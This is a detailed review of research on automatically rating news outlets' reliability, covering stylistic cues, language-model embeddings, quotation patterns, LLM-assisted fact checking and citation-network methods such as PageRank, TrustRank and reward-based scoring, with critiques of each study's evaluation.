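The 2018 study by Baly and colleagues set the pattern for later work. It covered 1,066 outlets with MBFC ratings (542 high, 268 mixed and 256 low). The researchers collected 10 to 100 articles from each outlet, for a total of 94,814, and computed 141 cues developed in an earlier project to detect fake news articles.

| Family | What the cues measure |
|---|---|
| Structure | Parts of speech, pronouns, function words, and whether a headline resembles clickbait |
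| Sentiment | Positive and negative wording |
| Engagement | Shares, reactions and comments on Facebook |
| Topic | Vocabulary of science or of personal concerns |
| Complexity | Range of vocabulary, readability, words expressing insight or certainty |
| Bias | Loaded and subjective wording |
| Morality | Words that appeal to moral values |

Unlike the other cues, engagement measures readers' behaviour rather than the text. The researchers computed the cues separately for headlines and article bodies. Earlier work had found that fake news stories pack a lot of information into the headline and use shorter, simpler and more repetitive text in the body.

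They averaged each cue over an outlet's articles and gave the averages to a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary leaving the widest gap between classes. They did the same with four other sources of information: the outlet's Wikipedia page, its Twitter account, the form of its web address, and its traffic rank. They then built a full system from all five sources and removed one at a time, a test called an ablation, to see how much each source adds to the rest.

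| Source | Accuracy alone | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 of full system without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article bodies | 64.4% | 58.0 | 56.2 (all article cues removed) |
| Article headlines | 59.6% | 53.2 | |
| Wikipedia page | 62.3% | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Twitter account | 54.8% | 48.2 | 59.5 |
| Web address | 53.3% | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| Traffic rank | 50.8% | 22.5 | 59.9 |
| Always answering "high" | 50.8% | 22.5 | |

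The full system scored 59.9 on macro-F1 and 65.5% on accuracy. Article bodies were the best single source, and the other four together added only two points of macro-F1. A system that used no articles still scored 56.2, less than four points below the full system, so much of the useful information in the articles was also available from other sources.

Wikipedia should be treated with some caution as a source because its pages may contain other people's judgments of the outlet. Baly and colleagues note that a page might say outright that a site is satirical. Even having a page was informative. That one yes-or-no cue reached 59.1% accuracy, about the same as all 141 headline cues together, although the headline cues did better on macro-F1. Such a cue favors well-known outlets, so it doesn't help with a new one.

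The web address did poorly alone, but removing it lowered the full system's score by 2.7 points, more than removing the Twitter account did. This may be because a Twitter account mostly repeats what Wikipedia already shows, that an outlet is established, while the address adds separate information. For example, the address exposes some imitation sites, such as ABCnews.com.co, which adds ".co" to a real broadcaster's address.

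### What replaced them

Embeddings have replaced these cues as predictors. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural language model produces for a passage, so that similar passages get similar lists. Researchers don't decide in advance that pronouns or certainty words matter, but they can't tell directly from an embedding which property of the writing produced a rating.

The 2020 study tested the change directly on 864 outlets from the same collection. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, the language model also used in the 49-outlet test, by training it further to distinguish between articles from high-rated and low-rated outlets. This training used about 30,000 articles from 298 outlets outside the 864. They then gave BERT roughly the first 500 words or word fragments of each article and averaged its output over each article and then over each outlet.

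BERT's article features scored 61.5 on macro-F1, against 55.5 for the hand-made cues. That was slightly better than the whole 2018 system, which also used Wikipedia, Twitter and web addresses and scored 61.1 on the same outlets. Adding the hand-made cues to BERT's features lowered the score to 59.3. The best combination of sources reached 67.3. According to the paper's discussion, this combination used articles, Twitter profiles and Wikipedia pages, but the row numbers in its results table indicate audience data instead of Wikipedia.

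Later embedding models can be used to predict ratings without fine-tuning. In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on embeddings of page text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to predict PC1, the composite score from 0 to 1. With the best of four embedding models, the predictions were off by 0.118 on average, compared with 0.167 when every outlet was given the average score. Using the text therefore reduced the error by a bit less than a third. The remaining average error is about the difference between the scores of Fox News (0.53) and Daily Kos (0.41), and the worst single prediction was off by 0.506.

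Embeddings did less well for outlets shared on Telegram. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* reports that a classifier using only text was 55% accurate on 1,222 outlets it had not seen, compared with 36% for random guessing. Always choosing the middle class, "questionable", would be right 45% of the time, since 549 of the 1,222 outlets belong to it. The researchers used a small embedding model and only the first 1,000 characters of each article, and they expect stronger models to do better.

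### Do quotations separate journalism from its imitations?

Quotations are a more promising cue than word choice because interviewing people is harder than copying vocabulary. Vincent, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Could Quoting Data Patterns Help in Identifying Journalistic Behavior Online?*, extracted quotations from the articles of 5,171 American sites and recorded each quotation's length, the speaker's gender, and whether the article gave the speaker a title.

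The clearest difference was in quotations of fewer than five words, which are often slogans such as "Build Back Better". They made up about half or more of all quotations on well-known disinformation sites, but usually less than 30% on mainstream news sites and less than 20% on many local news sites. The researchers' explanation is that reporters who interview people get whole sentences to print, while writers who comment on other people's stories quote only phrases.

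By that explanation, a high share of short quotations suggests that a site does little original reporting, which is different from publishing falsehoods. Opinion sites, blogs, and legal and trade sites also passed 50%, and Business Insider had a higher share than the mainstream press, perhaps because it rewrites a lot of breaking news. An honest commentary site would therefore do worse on this test than a dishonest site that padded its pages with copied agency stories.

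The gender of the people quoted was a weaker signal. About 80% of the quotations on conservative disinformation sites came from men, compared with 50% to 70% on most mainstream sites. Blogs with mostly male authors also quoted men overwhelmingly.

Vincent and colleagues compared 260 sites that an online collection labelled as conspiracy, clickbait, hate, satire and the like with 162 that MBFC rated high. Short quotations helped a set of decision trees separate the two groups more than any other cue, but the study did not test whether quotations can classify unseen sites. Most of the problem sites' articles came from a collection begun in 2016, while the archives that supplied most mainstream articles date from late 2019 and 2020. Some of the difference between the groups may reflect different years or different ways of extracting text. The extraction software was also less accurate on the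 problem sites, where it correctly detected whether a speaker had a title about 67% of the time, compared with about 86% in mainstream articles.

A rater would also need many articles from each site, because the proportions stabilized at about 1,000 articles and were still off by around 10% at 500. A site could invent long quotations, a weakness that the researchers acknowledge and that machine-written text makes worse.

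### Why style is indirect evidence

A calm, precise sentence can still be false, but it is easy to confuse a sentence's tone with its accuracy. In *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets*, Vargas, Jaidka and colleagues (2023) had annotators label 6,191 sentences from three Brazilian newspapers as "factual", "biased" or "quotes". "Factual" meant that the sentence described something impartially, and the annotators judged only the wording, without checking the claim. One sentence they labelled factual states that the UN criticised Germany over a gas agreement with Senegal, and it would have received the same label if the UN had never commented.

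A classifier trained on labels like these learns to recognise neutral prose. This can still help to rate outlets, because editors, training, time and a reputation to protect often lead to both neutral prose and accurate reporting. The two don't always occur together, though. A careful campaigning magazine may write angrily and still get its facts right, and a site that sets out to deceive can write like a news agency.

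Testing against MBFC's ratings makes style look more useful than it is, because MBFC's factual score includes marks for wording and sourcing, both partly visible on the page. A program that detects loaded words and missing sources is therefore partly predicting those marks, and it may agree with MBFC without having learned much about which stories are true. Baly and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2020, when their system did much better on political slant than on factuality. They wrote that to judge factuality, a system needs outside information to check the content against.

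### Learning the outlet instead of its accuracy

A classifier trained on articles that carry their outlet's label may simply learn to recognise the outlet, as Nakov, Sencar and colleagues warned. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) tested for this on a large collection of news articles, each labelled reliable or unreliable according to its outlet. The strongest model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which was given the headline and article together. The two labels were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

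| Test | Article-level accuracy |
|---|---|
| Test articles from outlets that also appear in the training set | 96.9% |
| The same, after shuffling the labels among outlets | 95.0% |
| Test articles only from outlets absent from the training set | 80.4% |

In the shuffled test, an outlet's label had nothing to do with its reliability, but all of its articles still shared one label. A model could score well only by recognising the outlet, and RoBERTa did so almost perfectly. The experiment does not show which features RoBERTa used, but a regular byline, a subscription notice or a house style would be enough.

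This shows that the model can memorise outlets, but not that memorisation explains the whole of the 96.9%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell by more than 16 points on unseen outlets but stayed well above 50%, so some of what it had learned carried over. How much carried over depended heavily on how the outlets were divided. Accuracy ranged from below 60% to above 90% across five random divisions, so a study that tried only one could have reported a figure near either end of that range.

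Zhou and colleagues also found that RoBERTa did best on unseen outlets whose articles resembled those of a training outlet with the same label. They warn that it may therefore do worse on new unreliable sites, which may not resemble old ones. The warning is sensible, but the evidence for it is partly circular. They measured resemblance using RoBERTa's own internal representations of the articles, and in these, outlets that it classifies correctly tend to be close to others with the same label.

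Majority voting over an outlet's articles raised accuracy on unseen outlets to 85.1%, compared with 69.3% for always choosing the more common label. Votes were less reliable for sites with fewer than 100 articles, and some were wrong even for sites with more than 1,000. Adding articles will not correct the error if the classifier misclassifies the outlet's style.

Topic causes a similar problem. In FakeNewsNet, a dataset that takes its articles from fact-checking websites, the words most typical of unreliable stories were "trump", "brad", "pitt" and "jenner". Fact-checkers had picked out many false stories about celebrities, so a program that counted words in headlines could score about 78% by treating celebrity names as a sign of unreliability. A BERT model that read the full article scored only 81%. In the larger collection, models tended to be right on headlines with sports words and wrong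 on those with political words, although accuracy matters most for political news. The passage of time caused less trouble. A model trained on articles from 2018 showed no steady decline on articles from 2019, though a bigger change in the news, such as the pandemic, might have caused one.

Classifiers have more difficulty with a different kind of site. When Kondrup and colleagues trained a classifier only on sites with misinformation labels and tested it on a mixture dominated by phishing pages and legitimate sites, its accuracy was 47.1%, lower than if it had given every site the same answer. The classifier used links as well as text. The test is severe, since phishing pages, which steal passwords, have little in common with conspiracy sites, but it shows that unreliable sites don't all share one style that a program can learn once.

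These findings weaken the outlet-level results of 2018 and 2020 less than they weaken article-level results. Both studies treated each outlet as a single item and never put the same outlet in both the training and test sets, so the classifier could not have memorised the outlets it was tested on. A subtler leak is still possible if one owner runs many sites from a shared template and some of them are in the training set while others are in the test set.

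### Checking the articles themselves

If style is a weak proxy for factuality and relying on an outlet's identity can mislead a system, the system could hide the identity and check what the articles claim. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* describes such a system, the Domain Credibility Evaluation Framework (DCEF). The researchers collected 25,141 articles from 300 outlets, 100 at each of MBFC's three credibility levels. DCEF receives the articles and their dates but not the outlet's name.

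DCEF runs a Google search on the text of each article and gives the results to Llama 3.3, an open-weight language model from Meta. Llama compares the article with these results and labels it factual, mixed or misleading. With three more prompts, DCEF has Llama judge whether the article is politically biased, whether it uses propaganda techniques, and whether its headline is deceptive. DCEF then calculates the share of the outlet's articles under each label and feeds the shares into a decision tree, a short flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a rating.

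Recent articles count for more. An article's weight depends on how many years separate it from the newest article in the outlet's sample:

weight = 1 ÷ (latest year − article year + 1)

Suppose the sample contains a factual article from 2026, a factual one from 2025 and a misleading one from 2023. Their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 1.75. The factual share is 1.5 ÷ 1.75, or 0.86. Without weights it would be 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If the misleading article were from 2026 and the factual ones from 2025 and 2023, the weighted share would be 0.43.

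The formula gives newer articles more weight because outlets improve and decline, and a rating should describe the outlet as it is now. MBFC has a five-year limit on failed fact checks for the same reason. The formula is crude in places. It uses calendar years, so an article from 31 December 2025 gets half the weight of one published the next day. It also has no effect when all the articles come from one year, so it can do little for new outlets.

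#### How much did the weighting help?

The researchers first used only the articles' factuality labels to predict MBFC's factual rating on a five-level scale. Weighting raised macro-F1 from 0.71 to 0.80 and accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95, averaged over five-fold cross-validation. On the same outlets, an adapted version of the method from *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* had a macro-F1 of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.85.

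The size of the gain is hard to determine because the paper's figures don't fit together. It reports nine errors without weighting and four with it, but accuracies of 0.90 and 0.95 on 300 outlets would mean about 30 errors and 15. An appendix mentions "91 test domains" for another experiment, and nine and four errors out of 91 would match the accuracies well. But a five-fold split of 300 outlets puts 60 in each test set, so it's unclear where 91 comes from.

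If the counts are right, the improvement rests on five outlets. Should all five changes have gone the same way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16. Weighting may also not be the only thing that changed. The paper's main text says that the unweighted version used the number of articles under each label, while the weighted version used shares. An outlet with 400 articles and one with four look very different as counts even if the same proportion is misleading, so part of the gain could come from switching to shares. (The worked examples in the appendix use shares for both versions, which would remove this doubt.)

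In one of those examples, the sample from cbssports.com held 16 factual articles, one mixed and one misleading. Weighting moved the factual share from 0.89 to 0.90, which changed the predicted rating from "mostly factual" to "high", MBFC's label. One more article could easily have moved the share that much in the other direction.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. The sample for act.tv held one article from 2025 and four from 2016, so the newest carried 71% of the weight and the five articles counted as fewer than two. Llama wrongly judged the newest one factual, which raised the outlet's predicted credibility from medium to high. Foxnews.com, which MBFC rates as low credibility, was predicted to have high credibility because its sample contained only one article, which was fine. The researchers found no errors among outlets with eight or more articles and recommend using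 more than eight recent ones.

#### New outlets

The most useful test for cold start, the problem of rating an outlet that has no record, used 60 outlets whose articles all appeared after the release of Llama 3.3 in December 2024. The researchers trained the decision tree on the other 240 outlets. DCEF was 92% accurate on the 60, and the five misratings mentioned earlier were each off by one level. With so few outlets, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%.

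Only 30 of the 60 outlets were new. The rest were established outlets with recent articles, and the paper doesn't give separate scores for the two groups. The test also used MBFC's credibility rating, which partly reflects an outlet's traffic and age, so predicting it is not the same as predicting factuality.

To check that hiding the name worked, the researchers gave Llama a random article from each of the 60 outlets and asked it to name the publisher, and it failed every time in three rounds. They did not test the other 240 outlets, where the check would have been more revealing. The articles for 111 of the 300 outlets came from public datasets, several years old, that Llama may well have seen in training. Some of these datasets are collections of fact-checked claims, which include articles because somebody doubted them and are therefore an unrepresentative sample of what an outlet publishes.

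#### Could the search results leak the answer?

Llama is not given the outlet's name, but Google results may still reveal it. A search for an article's text may return the article on the outlet's own site, copies elsewhere, a fact check of the story, or a page about the publisher, such as MBFC's review. The paper describes no filter for such results.

If the search returned an MBFC review of the publisher, the system would see the rating it is supposed to predict. This is probably the smaller danger, because a query made from a news story is more likely to return coverage of the same event than a review of the publisher. The search seems more likely to return the article itself or copies of it, and a false story would then count as factual because it agrees perfectly with its own copies.

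Fact checks are legitimate evidence, but failed ones weigh heavily in MBFC's factual score, so a system that finds the same checks will agree with MBFC partly for that reason. Relying on them is fine for reproducing MBFC's ratings with little effort, but less helpful for rating a new outlet that no fact-checker has looked at.

The prompt also offers no label for cases where the search finds nothing relevant, and Llama must call an article misleading if it does not align with the evidence. A small local paper could therefore lose marks for breaking a story nobody else has covered, unless Llama makes allowances that the prompt does not ask for.

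To measure how much these problems matter, the researchers could repeat the test with the outlet's own site, copies of the article and all rating sites blocked from the search results. A further run without fact-checking sites would show how well the system can judge stories that nobody has checked. The researchers acknowledge that live search makes their results hard to reproduce, and saving the retrieved pages would help.

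## What do citations between outlets reveal?

An outlet controls the text of its own pages but not whether other outlets link to them, so links from other newsrooms may be evidence about the outlet that doesn't depend on how it writes. A program can also record which outlets link to which, in any language, without analyzing the text of the articles.

### Citations as endorsements

*MediaRank* (Ye and Skiena, 2019) treats a link in a news story like a reference in an academic paper. Journalists link to reporting they rely on, so a link counts as an endorsement by a peer. The paper's ranking system, also called MediaRank, tracked about 50,000 news sites in 68 countries. Over five months in 2017 and 2018, it collected 23.4 million articles containing 65 million citations. About 66% of the citations led to the outlet's own pages. These are not endorsements by a peer, so the citation network uses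 only the other 22 million.

Ye scored the outlets with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages:

score(p) = α × Σ [score(q) ÷ links(q)] + (1 − α) ÷ N

The sum covers every site q that links to site p, links(q) is the number of sites that q links to, and N is the number of sites in the network. The constant α is usually 0.85. Each site's score is split equally among the sites it links to, so a site with a score of 0.020 that links to four others adds 0.85 × 0.005, or 0.00425, to each. A link from a high-scoring site therefore adds more than one from a low-scoring site with the same number of links. Because the scores depend on one another, the program starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle.

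The ranking depends on which links the program counts. When Ye included every link on a page instead of only those inside articles, Digg, a site where users share links, rose from 71st to 6th, and bna.com rose from 1,157th to 8th. Links outside the article text are often advertisements or sponsored stories.

Even with the right links, PageRank measures prominence more than accuracy. The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, did well on the PageRank score, which Ye calls reputation. Yet NewsGuard had given it 15 out of 100, according to data in *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2024). It lost places in the final MediaRank list only because it showed too many advertisements. Reputation has by far the largest weight in that list, and the smaller signals (popularity, breadth of coverage, political balance, advertising and promotion by automated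 accounts) don't involve checking stories either.

Outlets attract links for many reasons besides accuracy, such as speed, exclusives, and the amount they publish. MediaRank's top 500 outlets each published about 47 articles a day, against two or three for those ranked below 20,000th, so they gave other journalists far more to link to. PageRank also has no way to represent distrust, so it counts a link to a story the writer is criticising as an endorsement. An accurate local newspaper and a hoax site can both score low because nobody cites them.

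In Ye's test, MediaRank's order correlated positively with 34 of 35 published rankings of news outlets, with an average correlation of 0.58. But 22 of those 35 came from FeedSpot and AllYouCanRead, websites that publish lists of leading outlets by country and topic. Agreement with such lists shows that MediaRank can identify important outlets, but not that it can identify accurate ones.

### Spreading trust from known sites

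PageRank starts without any information about quality. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, added some by hand to help search engines find spam, meaning pages built to trick a search engine into ranking them highly. They observed that good pages seldom link to bad ones, because their authors have little reason to, but spam pages often link to good pages to look respectable.

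In PageRank, every site receives the same small allowance, (1 − α) ÷ N, regardless of which sites link to it. TrustRank instead divides the total allowance among a few sites, called seeds, that a person has checked and found good. Trust then flows from the seeds along links and shrinks at every step, because a site several links away is less likely to be good than one that a seed links to directly.

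Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites indexed by the AltaVista search engine. One of them inspected 1,250 candidates and kept 178 as seeds. To compare TrustRank with PageRank, they sorted sites by score into 20 groups and inspected a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest PageRank group was spam, while the top five TrustRank groups had virtually none.

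TrustRank makes two kinds of mistake that also matter for rating news outlets. In the paper's seven-page example, a good page with no inbound links scores 0, the lowest score. A bad page scores 0.13, higher than one of the good pages (0.12), because a good page links to it. On the real web, 13.2 million of the 31 million sites had no inbound links, so TrustRank could not separate the good ones from the bad. That does little harm in a search engine, where such sites rank near the bottom anyway. In a system for rating outlets, it is the cold-start problem, and it affects exactly the obscure sites that human raters haven't reached.

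Spam is also different from false news. A site that published invented stories but did not try to manipulate search engines would have counted as good.

### Do unreliable sites link to one another?

TrustRank spreads only trust. Whether distrust can spread the same way depends on the linking patterns of unreliable sites. For *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers* (2021), Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues collected links from 874 sites that appear on public lists of misinformation sources and from 888 popular sites that the researchers had judged trustworthy. Their main table counts the links on each site's top-level page.

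| Links from | To misinformation sites | To trustworthy sites | To sites in neither group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation sites | 1,404 (17.9%) | 343 (4.4%) | 6,098 (77.7%) |
| Trustworthy sites | 60 (0.6%) | 1,296 (13.5%) | 8,282 (85.9%) |

Among links to sites in either group, 80% of those from misinformation sites led to other misinformation sites, and 96% of those from trustworthy sites led to other trustworthy sites. Both kinds of link are informative, though a link from a trustworthy site is the stronger clue. When the researchers followed these links and collected the links on the pages they reached, the figures fell to 57% and 90%. Pages below the front page cite mainstream sources much more often than front pages do, so a link from an unreliable site is weaker evidence there.

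The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The trustworthy group consists of the most visited sites on the web, including Adobe, Salesforce and ESPN, and a software company has no reason to link to a conspiracy site. The news sites, only about a fifth of the group, sent 1.1% of their links to misinformation sites, still far below 17.9%. A fairer test would compare the misinformation sites with honest blogs of similar size that cover the same politics, but the study didn't include any.

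Common ownership explains some of the mutual linking. Eight health and science sites with names like cancer.news and climate.news linked to one another almost without exception, and all belonged to a company created by the founder of Natural News. Following their links turned up 102 sites with the same owner. Another three sites that linked to one another were registered to three different companies but had a single owner. Links can therefore help uncover hidden networks, but someone still has to check whether the sites publish falsehoods.

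A site doesn't necessarily publish misinformation just because it belongs to a group with many sites that do. Sehgal and colleagues used software to divide the network into communities, groups of sites that link to one another more than to outsiders. They write that misinformation sites "dominate" the five largest, but the shares were 89%, 47%, 38%, 87% and 82%, so in two of the five, most members weren't on the misinformation lists. Other research has also found clustering among unreliable sites. *A Golden Age* (2023), a study of conspiracy theories online, cites earlier work showing that sites about QAnon often had closer ties to misinformation sites than to authentic news.

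### Scoring outlets in both directions

Burdisso and colleagues combined these ideas in the most detailed study of citation-based ratings. Their citation network comes from Common Crawl's news archive. It uses 103 million articles from August of each year from 2019 to 2022, and it contains 17,057 English-language outlets with 909,354 arrows between them. Each arrow has a weight:

w(s, t) = links from s to t ÷ all links in the articles of s

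An outlet that publishes 1,000 links, 30 of them to Reuters, has an arrow to Reuters with a weight of 0.03.

The researchers then imagine a reader who moves from outlet to outlet by clicking links at random. The reward r(s) for arriving at outlet s is +1 if the outlet is already known to be reliable, −1 if it is known to be unreliable, and 0 if it has no rating. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the effect of rewards that are more clicks away. The setup comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions for reward, although this reader makes no choices. The study compares four ways of calculating an outlet's score.

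The forward method scores outlet s by adding up the rewards a reader who starts there can expect to collect. An outlet scores well if it leads readers to reliable outlets.

forward(s) = Σ w(s, t) × [r(t) + γ × forward(t)]

The backward method looks at where the reader came from. An outlet does well if reliable outlets lead readers to it.

backward(s) = r(s) + γ × Σ w(t, s) × backward(t)

Apart from scaling, this is TrustRank with link weights and with distrust as well as trust at the starting points.

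The combined method sums a forward score, which counts only the −1 rewards, and a backward score, which counts only the +1 rewards. An outlet's score rises when reliable outlets cite it and falls when it cites unreliable ones. This method follows the logic of TrustRank most closely, because being cited by an unreliable site never lowers an outlet's score.

The investment method adapts an algorithm for deciding which of several conflicting claims to believe. Every outlet starts with its own reward as its score and invests that score in the outlets it links to, in proportion to the link weights. Each outlet t therefore holds a pot:

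pot(t) = Σ w(s, t) × score(s)

The investors then collect. Outlet s gets a part of each pot that depends on its share of all the links that t receives:

new score(s) = score(s) + Σ w(s, t) × share(s, t) × pot(t)

The program repeats both steps n times.

#### A worked example

Suppose outlet A is known to be reliable, outlet B is known to be unreliable, and outlet X has no rating. A sends 10% of its links to X, and B sends 50%. X sends 80% of its links to A and 20% to B. All other links from A and B go to unrated outlets that link nowhere. The discount is 0.4.

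For the forward score, a reader leaving X expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.60 from the first click. The reader may also return to X through A or B and start again, which adds a little. Since forward(A) = 0.1 × 0.4 × forward(X) and forward(B) = 0.5 × 0.4 × forward(X), the whole calculation becomes:

forward(X) = 0.60 + 0.0288 × forward(X), so forward(X) = 0.60 ÷ 0.9712 ≈ +0.62

For the backward score, A passes on a tenth of its +1 and B passes on half of its −1. That gives 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −0.16, and the same loops through A and B apply:

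backward(X) = −0.16 + 0.0288 × backward(X), so backward(X) = −0.16 ÷ 0.9712 ≈ −0.16

The combined method also gives about −0.16 (−0.21 for citing B, plus 0.04 for the citation from A), though with other numbers it would differ from the backward score. The investment method gives exactly 0. X starts with nothing to invest, and it can collect only from A and B, whose pots are empty because only X links to them.

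The forward and backward scores disagree because X controls which outlets it cites but not which outlets cite it. If X stopped linking to B and sent every link to A, its forward score would rise from 0.62 to 1.02, while its backward score would stay at about −0.16. Links to reputable newspapers are easy to add, and sites that imitate credible news have an obvious reason to add them, so they are weak evidence about an outlet.

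The backward score counts B's links against X even if X did nothing to invite them, so an honest outlet loses points when an unreliable site links to it often. The weights also ignore how many links each site has published. B's 50% counts five times as much as A's 10%, even if B has published 20 links and A 20,000.

The investment method also rewards outgoing links, though this is less obvious. Suppose A sends 10% of its links to another outlet, C, so that C's pot is 0.1. If X now sends 1% of its own links to C, and these are 1% of all the links C receives, X collects 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001. This is tiny, but Burdisso and colleagues classify any outlet with a score above zero as reliable. X would therefore be classified as reliable for linking to a site that a reliable outlet also links to, which is as easy as linking to the reliable outlet itself.

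### How well did the scores match human ratings?

The researchers tested the methods on the 1,066 outlets from Baly and colleagues' 2018 study and on a larger set of 5,332 outlets, whose labels they took from MBFC, Wikipedia's list of perennial sources, lists of fake news sites, and 85 NewsGuard ratings. The methods can only score outlets in the citation network, and most of the unreliable outlets weren't in it.

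| Label | 2018 set | In the network | Larger set | In the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 542 | 294 (54%) | 2,446 | 1,630 (67%) |
| Mixed | 268 | 85 (32%) | 1,461 | 321 (22%) |
| Unreliable | 256 | 21 (8%) | 1,425 | 166 (12%) |

Some of the missing sites had probably closed by 2019, and others may never have been in Common Crawl's news archive. Either way, the tests measure how the methods perform on sites established enough to be in that archive. The 21 unreliable outlets are also too few to show much. To get enough unreliable examples, the researchers counted "mixed" outlets as "unreliable". They also ran a third test on the larger set without the mixed outlets.

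The figures below are macro-F1, averaged over five-fold cross-validation.

| Method | 2018 set (400 outlets) | Larger set (2,117) | Larger set without "mixed" (1,796) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reliable" | 42.3 | 43.5 | 47.6 |
| Forward | 61.5 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Backward | 72.7 | 74.7 | 78.9 |
| Combined | 69.3 | 56.0 | 59.2 |
| Investment | 72.8 | 75.5 | 81.1 |

The backward method beat the forward method by 11 to 17 points in all three tests, which supports the view that being cited is better evidence than citing. The investment method did about as well as the backward method, and the small differences between them could be chance. This result complicates that view, because an outlet's investment score depends on its own outgoing links. Perhaps few sites in the network chose their links to influence a rating, so it had not yet mattered that outgoing links are easy to add.

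The combined method has the best rationale but did badly on the larger set, where it labelled 43% of the reliable outlets as unreliable. Burdisso and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch of scale. The forward half is an average over an outlet's links, while the backward half is a sum over all the outlets that link to it, so the two need not balance at zero.

Macro-F1 hides a large difference in performance between the classes. On the 2018 set, the backward method found only 39% of the outlets labelled unreliable, and the researchers suggest that it was detecting only the easy cases. None of the four methods mislabelled a reliable outlet on that set, but they mislabelled between 9% and 43% of reliable outlets in the larger set, and the paper doesn't explain why. On the larger set, the backward method found 61% of the unreliable and mixed outlets, but about four in ten of the outlets it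 flagged were reliable. The investment method missed 38% of the unreliable outlets even in the best result, a macro-F1 of 81.1.

On the 400 outlets from 2018, every citation method except the forward one also beat Baly and colleagues' 2018 and 2020 classifiers, which scored 67.9 and 65.2. Classifying an outlet as reliable only when the investment method and the 2018 classifier agreed raised macro-F1 to 77.5.

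The researchers tuned the methods on the same data they used to evaluate them. They tried 19 values of the discount, ran five-fold cross-validation with each, and reported the best result. This makes the scores too high, though probably only slightly, since each method has only one setting to tune. It can't account for the gap between forward and backward, but it is another reason to ignore differences of a point or so.

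The backward method worked best with low discounts, between 0.15 and 0.3. With a discount of 0.15, a rated outlet two links away counts for only 15% as much as one that links directly with the same weights. An unlabeled outlet's backward score is therefore close to a weighted count of the rated outlets that cite it. More data also helped, as the network that merged all four Augusts always did better than the network from any single August.

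#### The correlation of 0.80

The paper's abstract highlights a Spearman correlation of 0.80 between the backward scores and NewsGuard's scores for 85 outlets. The researchers got this result by giving the program the reliability labels of those same 85 outlets. Outlets labelled reliable start at +1 and those labelled unreliable start at −1, so most of the right order is in place before the program follows any links.

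The labels alone would produce nearly the same number. In the dataset, 60 of the 85 are reliable and 25 are unreliable, and NewsGuard's verdict follows from its score, so every reliable outlet outscores every unreliable one. A ranking with just two levels, reliable and unreliable, would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.79 with NewsGuard's scores. (The figure would change if some of the 85 were missing from the network.)

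When the researchers removed the labels of the 85 outlets, the correlation for the backward method fell to 0.67. This figure is a better measure of how well links predict the rating of an unrated outlet. PageRank reached 0.54 without any labels, and the forward method reached 0.30 using the labels of other outlets. Prominence therefore helps somewhat to identify well-rated outlets, at least in a sample that includes both the BBC and The Gateway Pundit, a far-right site. With only 85 outlets, the 0.67 has a margin of error of roughly 0.12 either way, so the backward method's advantage over PageRank is uncertain.

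#### Outlets that nobody cites

A new outlet may have no inbound links. Burdisso and colleagues recommend giving it a score of zero and reading that as "undetermined", but their classification rule treats zero as unreliable. A system that applied the rule as written would label reliable new outlets unreliable if no rated outlet had cited them yet. A third category for outlets with little or no evidence would fix this, but fewer outlets would be rated.

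### Factuality labels and the age of a site

*Mapping the Media Landscape* applies the same network and the same four methods to MBFC's factual ratings. The methods ranked in the same order as in the earlier study, with macro-F1 scores of 88.0 for investment, 85.1 for backward, 71.4 for combined and 57.6 for forward. These scores are higher than the earlier ones largely because the task was easier. The researchers tested only whether the program could separate outlets rated high from those rated low, and left out mixed outlets, which make up more than a third of the 3,920 in their dataset.

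According to the paper's text, the investment method identifies almost all of the low outlets. But its results table gives an F1 of 99.0 for high outlets and 77.0 for low ones, and the class sizes fit the table. The published scores imply that low outlets made up only about 3% to 5% of the test. Always answering "high" would then have been right at least 95% of the time, so the method's accuracy of 98.1% is less impressive than it looks. (The paper gives 83.8% for the constant answer, which doesn't fit its other figures.) The F1 of 77.0 for low outlets is a good result and more useful than the overall accuracy.

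The researchers worry that the method may be measuring how long a site has existed. Earlier work had found that a domain's age helps identify disinformation sites, which tend to be short-lived. An outlet that existed throughout the four years of the network had more time to collect links than one that appeared in 2021. If age explains much of the result, the method will underrate honest new outlets and overrate old sites that have always published falsehoods. The study does not compare high- and low-factuality outlets of the same age, which would have tested this.

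### Copying as a kind of citation

Besides linking to one another, outlets reprint each other's stories. Gruppi, Horne and Adalı (2021), in *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are*, built a network of these reprints from 713,000 articles that 194 sources published in 2018. Their program converts each article into a list of word weights, in which rare words count for more, and compares articles from different sources that appeared within five days of each other. If two lists are at least 85% similar, the program treats the later article as a copy of the earlier one.

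A site that reprints articles from a known conspiracy site probably belongs in the same category. Copying may also be harder to disguise than writing style, because a site that publishes falsehoods would have to write its own articles to stop copying from its usual sources. It could still reprint news agency stories to look respectable, as some imitation sites do.

The researchers chose 25 sources with NewsGuard scores above 90 and 27 that scored below 40 or that another list, Open Sources, had marked as fake, unreliable or conspiracy. They described each source's place in the copying network with node2vec, which takes many random walks through a network and gives similar lists of numbers to sources that appear on the same walks. A classifier then labelled individual articles from sources it had not seen in training. It was 80% accurate using the copying network alone and 69% accurate using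 the best text cues. Each test used about ten sources, all from the extremes of the scale, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate the method would be for outlets in the middle.

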